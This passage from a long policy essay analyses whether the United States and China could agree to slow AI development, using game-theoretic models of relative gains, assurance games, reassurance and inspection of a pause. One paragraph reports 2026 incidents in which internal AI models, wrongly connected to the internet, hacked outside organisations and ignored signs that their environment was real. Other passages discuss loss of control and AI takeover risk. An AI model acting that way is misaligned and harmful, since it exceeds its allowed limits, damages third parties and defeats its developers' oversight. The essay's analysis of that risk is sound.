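| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The last column assumes that one country, say the United States, would keep the equal deal itself. It gives the chance of Chinese cheating at which the United States would do just as well to race, which is (1 − r)/(2 + r). At r = 0.75, an equal deal is still better than a race if both sides keep it, but a one-in-ten chance of being cheated makes racing better. Concern for relative gains therefore makes checking compliance much more important, even for deals that it does not rule out.

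The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen, which leave out any chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both countries. More generally, a deal that improves on a race by *a* for oneself and *b* for the rival is worth signing when *a* is greater than *r* times *b*. As *r* rises, deals that favor the rival fail first, and equal deals remain worth signing until *r* reaches 1.

Grieco's formula gives the same result. He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. This formula ranks outcomes as the model above does when r = k/(1 + k), which stays below 1 however large k becomes. Such a state would always prefer an equal deal to an evenly matched race, provided it could trust the other side to comply.

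Dodge and Hochberg's prediction requires a stronger assumption. If China would sign only agreements that improved its position relative to the United States, its r would have to be at least 1, and it would reject an equal deal even if that deal made China safer. They might mean only that China will sign when signing serves its interests, but that is true of every government and rules out very little. Their evidence of conflicting aims shows a serious rivalry, but not that Beijing would turn down protection from a danger to itself because Americans would be protected too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) criticizes some works on the subject for insisting on a single logic and playing down other motives. The same criticism applies here, since Beijing could want both an advantage over the United States and fewer accidents.

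An equal deal on AI is much harder to define. Each government will measure its gains against what it thinks would have happened without the deal, and the two may disagree about that. Suppose a pause froze the American lead at eight months, McGuire's estimate. An American official who expected the lead to grow to eighteen months would see a loss of ten months, while a Chinese official who expected to catch up would see a loss of eight. Each would think the pause favoured the other side, and both could refuse it in good faith. If both instead expected to lose ground, the same pause would look attractive to both.

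### Replies to the realists

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argues that they matter much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, in a variation on the model, that joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, cheating on a compliant rival 3, a race 2, and being cheated 1. A country that expects its rival to comply will then want to comply too, as long as r is below one third. Above that, it will want to cheat to get ahead. Snidal's reply therefore works better for mild rivalries than for bitter ones.

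Snidal also finds that relative gains matter even less when there are more than two competitors. If other states are cooperating with one another, a state that refuses every deal in which its partner gains slightly more will fall behind them all. This is a strong reply about trade among many countries, but it offers little support for an agreement between the only two leading AI powers. More competitors may even make restraint harder, unless they join it. Trading partners get ahead of countries that stay out, whereas two countries that slow their AI development lose ground to any capable country that does not.

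Robert Powell offered a different answer in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but a partner that gains more today may use its advantage to attack tomorrow. If the losses from fighting would be small enough for the stronger side to benefit from war, unequal gains are dangerous and cooperation breaks down; otherwise, states can tolerate them.

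Powell's argument is encouraging as long as nuclear deterrence holds, because neither country could easily turn an ordinary lead in AI into a successful war. It becomes alarming if AI could let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces or stop its retaliation. The argument also covers only the danger of attack, while critics of restraint worry as well about who will set the rules for AI and whose surveillance technology will spread. A country could gain that influence without using force.

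Robert Jervis explained how two states might race even if neither wanted to dominate. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive AI work is hard to tell from offensive work because, as Dodge and Hochberg note, AI has many uses. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is less clear, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both the attacker and the people fixing it.

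Dodge rejects much of this picture. She argues that America's adversaries arm themselves to achieve political goals, with little regard for what the United States does. After the Cold War, the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads and reduced its forces, yet China later launched a major nuclear build-up. This is useful evidence against the hope that Beijing will follow an American example. But the American restraint was largely unilateral, so Beijing did not have to give up anything in return. The episode is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer that lapsed if it refused. A government can also ignore a rival's restraint and still react strongly to its threats.

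Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that cooperation can be a form of self-help. An agreement exposes a state to cheating, but a state that races may lose or frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous. A selfish state should choose arms control when the risks of racing are greater. Glaser's argument seems stronger for China, which is behind, than for the United States. An American government confident of winning would be persuaded only if it thought racing could still end badly, for example if it lost control of its AI systems or China attacked before they were finished.

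Glaser and Mearsheimer start from similar assumptions but give nearly opposite advice because they weigh the risks differently. For AI, the theory provides no value for r, no estimate of whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and no way to tell whether China's leaders are mainly frightened or mainly ambitious. The last gap is especially important because reassurance can help if they are frightened but might only encourage them if they are ambitious.

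### How the United States might reassure China

If American AI frightens China, the United States could respond by showing that it would not abuse its power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how it might do this. In their sense of "restraint", the United States would keep building powerful AI but commit not to use it for "trampling", their term for threatening another country's survival.

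They worry about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way across every form of power and keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide one, since the leading country would still have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. But a rival that expected the leading country to gain such an advantage might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation.

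Two problems make an American promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger, when a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, might change in the meantime, so even a sincere president cannot vouch for a successor who has far more power.

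Spending money alone would not prove sincerity. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend as much and wait. Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for betraying a foreign adversary, and a dominant United States might not care what other governments thought.

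Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and a deposit that large may be politically impossible. If the United States became powerful enough, it might also take the chips back by force.

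The most ambitious option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with trampling. Developers do not yet know how to make models refuse reliably, and China would also have to be confident that no secret system existed. Another problem is that AI might help invent a weapon that worked without any AI.

Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures in the near term. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Congress could demand consultation before a first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. They warn that some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming.

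They argue for trying because China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Washington would then only need to reduce China's fear enough to make a preventive attack unattractive. The promise also would not have to last forever if China expected to catch up eventually.

Reassurance of this kind could also make an unequal pacing deal easier to accept. By Powell's reasoning, China could tolerate a continuing American lead if it believed the United States would not exploit that lead. This would weaken Salib's prediction that Beijing will refuse to stay in second place, though China might still want parity for prestige or commerce.

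A deal that let China catch up would require China to reassure the United States, which would probably be harder. Several of Patell and Guest's measures rely on an independent legislature or on voters who can punish a broken promise, and China has much weaker versions of both. Limits on development would avoid some of this difficulty. If neither government had a capability, neither would have to promise not to use it, but each would need good evidence that the other was not building it.

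## Which game the two countries are playing

The payoffs used earlier to compare a deal with a race left out the chance that the race ends in disaster for both countries. Some supporters of restraint think critics make the same mistake. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that expects its rival to hold back will want to hold back too, and will have little reason to cheat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted by a philosophy teacher to the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, criticizes most people in the debate for assuming that a country would race even if its rival held back. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how each government ranks four outcomes.

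### Four outcomes and three games

| | The rival holds back | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | C: both show restraint | S: this country shows restraint alone |
| **This country advances** | T: this country advances alone | R: both race |

A country that was certain its rival was holding back would choose by comparing T with C, and one that was certain its rival was advancing would compare R with S.

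| Game | Ranking | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Advance whatever the rival does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race |
| Assurance game | C > T > R > S | Do whatever the rival does |
| Restraint always best | C > T and S > R | Hold back whatever the rival does |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but would chase a rabbit if he thought the others were about to leave.

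An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs monitoring and penalties that change the incentives. In an assurance game, neither country wants to break the agreement first, and the problem is convincing each that the other won't. The agreement can still fail, because if both countries expect a race, both will race even though neither wants one.

### A worked example

The economist Li Gan supplies formulas for the four outcomes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Let Y be the value a country places on surviving, apart from any strategic control it gains through AI, and Z the extra value of having all of that control. Active development costs c and pausing costs d. When both countries hold back or both race, each has half the control. With a catastrophe risk of p₀ under joint restraint and p whenever anyone advances, the payoffs are:

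- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + ½Z) − d
- T = (1 − p)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p)(Y + ½Z) − c
- S = (1 − p)Y − d

Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4, c at 0.8, d at 0.2 and p₀ at 0.1. He makes the risk 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. To see how the game changes with the level of risk, suppose instead that the risk is the same whether one country advances or both do.

| Risk from any advance | C | T | R | S | Game |
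|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Assurance game |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Restraint always best |

At a risk of 34%, advancing alone is worth no more than joint restraint, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Between 34% and 70%, it is an assurance game. Above 70%, a country does better to hold back even if its rival advances. Joining the race would add 0.6 to its losses, and its chance of surviving to enjoy its half of the control would be too small to make up for that.

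These percentages illustrate the logic and are not estimates. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z, and the boundaries move a good deal when those values change:

| Values used | Prisoner's dilemma below | Restraint always best above |
|---|---|---|
| Survival 1, control 4 | 34% | 70% |
| Survival 1, control 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Survival 1, control 8 | 43% | 85% |
| Survival 20, control 4 | 15% | 70% |

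A government that values control four times as highly as survival will take large risks to gain control. If it values survival at 20 instead, the dilemma disappears once racing is more than five percentage points riskier than restraint. Much of the disagreement about which game the countries are playing is therefore about what their leaders want.

The formulas also assume that restraint leaves each country with half the control, which is reasonable for a temporary pause but less so for a permanent ban on superintelligence. If a ban denied the prize to both countries, C would fall to 0.7, and both would rather race than hold back together at any risk below 50%. Between 50% and 70% they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of risk would produce an assurance game. So the argument that danger makes restraint attractive is weaker for a ban than for a pause.

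More danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If a lone advance carries a 20% risk and a race carries 60%, T is 3.2, C is 2.5, S is 0.6 and R is 0.4. Each country would like to advance alone, but if its rival advanced first, it would do better to hold back than to race. A threat to answer cheating by resuming development is therefore not credible. Game theorists call this situation chicken. Gan runs into the same problem when he uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which he calculates at 2.3% for a three-year joint pause and 80% for a race. The leading country would let a cheating rival continue until about six months of safety research had lowered the risk of a race enough for it to resume development.

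### What the fear of losing changes

Under the formula for S, a country that holds back while its rival wins loses only control. Critics who expect Chinese dominance to be terrible would reasonably call this too optimistic. If living under the rival's control reduces the value of surviving by 3, then at a 50% risk S falls from 0.3 to −1.2. C and T stay the same because neither involves defeat.

The prisoner's dilemma therefore still ends at a risk of 34%, but a country now needs to be much more confident that its rival will hold back before it will join an agreement. If it expects the rival to hold back with probability q, holding back is worth qC + (1 − q)S and advancing is worth qT + (1 − q)R. Holding back is the better choice when q is at least (R − S)/(R − S + C − T). The fear of defeat raises that minimum from 33% to 70% at a 50% risk, and from 67% to 89% at a 40% risk. With that fear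 included, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does only once the risk reaches 88%.

(This treats a race as ending in shared control. If it were a coin toss for total control, half the loss would also come off R, and the minimum at a 50% risk would be 59%.)

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains a similar result. It responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive work. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but Ash thinks building AGI amounts to using it, so a country that held back from building it could not retaliate. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

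In the essay's model, each side gets nothing if neither builds. If they race, the winner gains W if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone suffers a loss D if it doesn't. Advancing alone stops being attractive when the chance of losing control passes W/(W + D), however bad it would be to lose to the rival. That threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is ninety-nine times W.

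This is a good answer to Ash's figure, but it doesn't fully answer his fear. Just above the boundary, a country must be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the risk of doom is 15%, the required confidence is still 63%. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. The objection that China cannot be trusted is therefore relevant in either game, though in an assurance game better information could answer it.

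### What the race models assume

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later researchers started from. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they all expect to be very powerful, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks helps more than skill does. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that the teams are less safe when they know more about one another. This complicates the case for the two countries sharing information about their progress, although the model describes rivals deciding how carefully to race, not parties to an agreement to stop.

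According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) worked out how much safety countries would choose under different assumptions about what each knew of the other's capabilities, and how the danger depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning would be.

More recent models cover when countries would choose restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, describes two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer added harm from accidents, misuse or conflict. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating while the rival stays at the baseline pace exceeds that harm. For example, if accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, the expected gain is 30% of the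 difference in value between finishing first and second. If the shared harm is larger than that, the countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. Abraham and colleagues find that this works less well for AGI, because its arrival ends the game and may leave no chance to punish cheating. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably still distant and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. That gives some support to people who want an agreement soon, before either government thinks it is about to win.

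In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add differences in capability. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. By their formulas, a joint pause between two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. For a country to pause while its rival races, that ratio must reach about 8.9. In the paper's second example, where the countries are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

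The model also has a case that should worry Washington, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leading country pauses and the follower keeps racing. A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice would pause even against a racing rival once the harm from catastrophe reached about 1.4 times the value of winning. The follower would keep racing against a paused leader until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value. Between those figures, the critics' scenario occurs even though both governments agree about the danger, and without Chinese deception or American naivety. Contrary to McGuire's expectation, a larger American lead would therefore not necessarily make China more willing to stop, though the model leaves out the fear of reprisal on which he relies.

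When both countries show restraint, someone still develops AGI at the baseline pace in the RAND model, or superintelligence with perfect safety in Roussel and colleagues' model. Both models are therefore closer to pacing than to a ban, and they probably make restraint look like less of a sacrifice than an indefinite halt would be.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue most firmly that the two countries are playing an assurance game. They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Under those assumptions, they argue, three risks each lower the value of advancing alone: a rival might attack data centres to prevent an American victory, an uncontrolled system could defeat its own makers, and whoever controlled a successful American system could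 overthrow democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a country needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. But in another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, a state concerned with survival would build superintelligence. For restraint to be the better choice, the United States would need to be 90% confident that China would hold back.

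Their conclusion also depends on the defensive realist view of states, which fits poorly with the AI Action Plan's goal of "global dominance". A government that wants to dominate may prefer advancing alone to joint restraint, even after accounting for the danger.

The value of winning is also disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is riskier than its supporters think and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. In the worked example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the danger reaches 34%, but halving the value of control from 4 to 2 lowers that threshold to 20%. The case for restraint is therefore stronger if winning is worth less, even if estimates of the danger stay the same.

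### The reply that the danger is small, or that leaders don't believe in it

Critics can accept this algebra and still argue that the true risk falls in the range where the prisoner's dilemma applies, which the models don't rule out. If developers will probably be able to control advanced AI, and controlling it would be enormously valuable, each country should want to be the only one advancing.

It is harder to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI while also claiming that AI will give the winner overwhelming military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that such power requires an extremely rapid jump in capability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to keep up. A rapid jump would also leave developers the least time to learn to control the system. This link is theoretical, and someone might find a reliable method of control before the jump. But if someone dismisses the risk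 because they expect AI to change slowly, that slow change would also reduce the winner's military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives one reason to expect slow change, which is that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they transform an economy.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a subtler argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He thought that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake, so the temptation to race would grow along with the fear. The worked example partly supports him, since doubling the value of control raises the boundary where the prisoner's dilemma ends from 34% to 43%. But the boundary never passes 55%, however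 valuable control is, because joint restraint already gives each country half the control at lower risk. Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger under a permanent ban that gave neither country control.

Another possibility is that the danger is real but the people in charge don't believe in it. Governments act on the risk they perceive, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts the risk at 50% and the other at 20%. The sceptic gets 3.2 from advancing alone and 2.5 from joint restraint, so it advances. The worried government can foresee this and advances as well, because it gets 0.7 from joining the race and 0.3 from holding back. The RAND model cannot represent this case because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks, a limitation they acknowledge.

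Judging by public statements, the sceptical government might be the American one. Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, while Xi Jinping, in a speech quoted by the Center for American Progress, wanted to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, soon after the 2025 statement calling for a ban. Neither the speech nor the roadmap establishes how Beijing ranks the four outcomes, because a speech is easy to give and a company's plan is not a government's.

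Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, whose officials have largely stressed speed and dominance. The evidence shows that governments can come to take the risk more seriously, but it is weak evidence that they are still doing so.

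Leaders might also have personal reasons to accept more danger than their citizens would. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that reaching superintelligence quickly could allow an individual to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think this way yet, but thought that heads of AI companies might.

### How large the risk looks in 2026

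In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The victims in OpenAI's case included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called that attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control might look like.

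Anthropic reviewed four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The incidents show that capable models can take serious actions their developers did not intend. They are weaker evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown or seize lasting power, and they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

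People mostly rely on expert judgement for probabilities, and those judgements vary widely. Roussel and colleagues summarise surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. In the largest, with more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Among company leaders, Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero". Researchers answered the largest survey in 2023, so their answers could not take account of the incidents of 2026.

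Putting these figures straight into the worked example would be a mistake, because most of them concern the danger from AI in general, and a government choosing between restraint and a race needs to know how much danger the race adds. A high overall risk would be a poor reason to accept a pause that only postponed the same catastrophe, though even a moderate risk could be a strong reason if the pause gave researchers time to solve the problem of control. The added danger could also include war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race might lead states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

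Even if experts agreed on the risk, that might not settle which game the countries are playing. With a 15% risk from racing and 10% under restraint, Gan's values give a clear prisoner's dilemma, but a government that valued survival at 20 would be exactly on the boundary. The AI Futures Project's working figure of a 75% risk from full-speed development would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, while the 25% that Gan uses as a lower case would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

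## Cheating: what a secret advance gains and how fast it must be caught

Suppose the critics are right about the game, and each country would gain by cheating on a pause that the other kept. An agreement could still hold if cheating were a bad enough gamble. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when it would be. He sets joint restraint at 2.5 for each country, a breakout that the rival never answers at 3.2, a race at 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. (The earlier worked example gives the formulas behind these figures.)

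### The cheater's gamble

The leading country first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then chooses in secret whether to pause or advance. When only one advances, inspectors may discover it within the response window. The country that paused can then restart its programme, and the two race as they would have without an agreement.

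Cheating adds 0.7 to a country's payoff if it succeeds and subtracts 1.5 if it fails, so a country breaks even when the chance of failure is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Above that, even a government with no scruples about breaking treaties does better by complying.

Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to uncover a violation. This helps the case for restraint, because monitoring could deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts.

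Several weak checks might therefore be enough. Three independent checks, each with a 12% chance of detecting a breakout in time, would together have a 32% chance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a similar calculation for its proposal to fit AI chips with tamper-resistant devices that can prove what the chips have been doing. If a country slipped 1,000 sabotaged devices into production and inspectors tested one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one sabotaged device. But a government that had planned a breakout for years would try to defeat all the checks together, so the checks might not fail independently.

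A country that cheated at the 32% threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at that level makes cheating unattractive on average, but it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or wants control of AI more than Gan assumes. If a country valued that control twice as highly, it would cheat unless the chance of detection reached 50%. If the United States wanted to hold the chance of a successful Chinese breakout to 10%, inspectors would need six times as many findings a month as the 32% threshold requires.

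Extra penalties would reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If sanctions cut a discovered cheater's payoff from 1.0 to zero, a 22% chance would be enough. In the basic game, though, the only punishment is the resumed race, so deterrence depends on the compliant country restarting. With these payoffs it would, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Restarting regains a share of control worth 1.2, minus 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 for the added danger to everything else the country values.

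The game also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that a restart within the window fully restores the compliant country's position. Real inspectors would sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm could start a race that neither country wanted.

### What the two countries would pay

Each country gains 1.5 from joint restraint compared with a race, 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. For illustration, Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs each country 0.86 at the start and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

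The cost of monitoring also limits how much safety the agreement can provide. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate 51% of breakouts would still succeed in a 12-month window. Reducing that share to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries would not sign.

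China may want control of AI more than the United States does, as many critics believe. If China alone valued control twice as highly as in the example, the burden of deterring it would be 1.56 for each country, and the United States would narrowly refuse the agreement. China would gain enough from the agreement to make up the difference, but the two countries would have to agree to split the burden unequally.

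These costs include money and staff but not the security risk of inspection. For example, inspectors might learn where a country keeps its military data centres, and its government might consider that a bigger problem than the expense of the inspectors.

An agreement that both countries could keep can still fail. If each expects the other to cheat from the first day, both do better to race, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after they sign. Gan shows only that rivals who distrust each other could keep a pause under his assumptions, not that they would.

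### Why time works against a pause

During a pause, model development stops but companies keep installing chips. A cheater that starts a year into the pause therefore has more compute than one that starts on the first day, and needs less time to match the leader's paused models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower starts six months behind.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
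|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of deterrence exceeds the agreement's value. The gap between the two countries' best models is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem. A fixed inspection standard would fail too. If inspectors had to find any violation within a year, discovering a breakout after ten months would meet the standard, but a follower that broke out at month 12 would have overtaken the leader 8.6 months later.

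The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The safety research makes cooperation more valuable. If the follower matched the leader's safety work during a 36-month pause, the simulated risk of catastrophe would fall by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk he assumes under restraint, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer if this raised the price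 of monitoring by less than 27%.

The game stops applying at month 31.8, but this doesn't mean cooperation fails then. The example pause lasts 36 months, so both countries would restart before a breakout begun after month 31.8 could succeed. In a longer pause, half-price monitoring would stop being enough at about month 37.

The shrinking window is a much stronger argument against long pauses than against short ones. It also gives some support to McGuire's advice to extend the American lead first, because a follower that is further behind needs longer to catch up. If China had as much compute as the United States and borrowed no ideas from it, a pause would be supportable at the start only if China were at least 11.6 months behind. With a quarter of the American compute, the minimum would be 4.9 months. But a larger lead may make China less interested in the agreement. If the United States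 would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, China would gain less from restraint, and the last supportable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9.

The United States might cheat as well. Gan assumes that throughout the pause, China would have 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.

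Both high and low levels of danger limit the agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's pessimistic estimates, the threat to restart isn't credible at first, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a milder 25% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but restraint is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring within days.

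The critics' case is strongest if a temporary lead is decisive. Suppose the follower broke out on the first day and the leader still waited out the full 36 months. The follower would overtake the leader's frozen model, but it would have no one to copy, and its own research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace. After restarting on schedule, the leader would still be the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. If winning means building such AI first, the breakout fails. In this scenario, it is dangerous only if the cheater can use a brief lead to do something decisive, such as attack the leader's data centres.

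### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's timetable for a pause from 2035 to 2040, is a harder test than Gan's three-year example. The project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* came out in July 2026 and called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side could audit. The forecasters think they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to build military AI, it would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) and gain a decisive advantage. The agreement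 is meant to last about that long.

Gan's follower needs months instead of a decade, even though it does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. It is faster mainly because its target is much nearer, the leader's frozen model instead of superintelligence, and because 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas. The danger of a small hidden programme therefore depends largely on whether matching or slightly passing the frozen frontier is enough to win. The forecasters' own figure is also uncertain, as *Additional research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess with "substantial uncertainty". One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* suggested that researchers might discover a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. Both governments could then run it secretly, and counting chips would reveal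 little.

A country could also break out with the chips in its declared data centres, by deceiving or expelling the inspectors. It would then have far more compute than a hidden project, and the shrinking window would matter more. How quickly the window shrank would depend on how fast compute grew. The scenario has compute growing by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, according to figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Compute would then double every 12 to 36 months, much more slowly than Gan assumes. Refitting his equations to those rates gives approximate dates for the end of cooperation:

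| Compute doubles every | If China is six months behind | If the countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Gan's assumption) | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
| 12 months | Month 35 | Month 22 |
| 18 months | Month 51 | Month 31 |
| 36 months | After month 60 | Month 60 |

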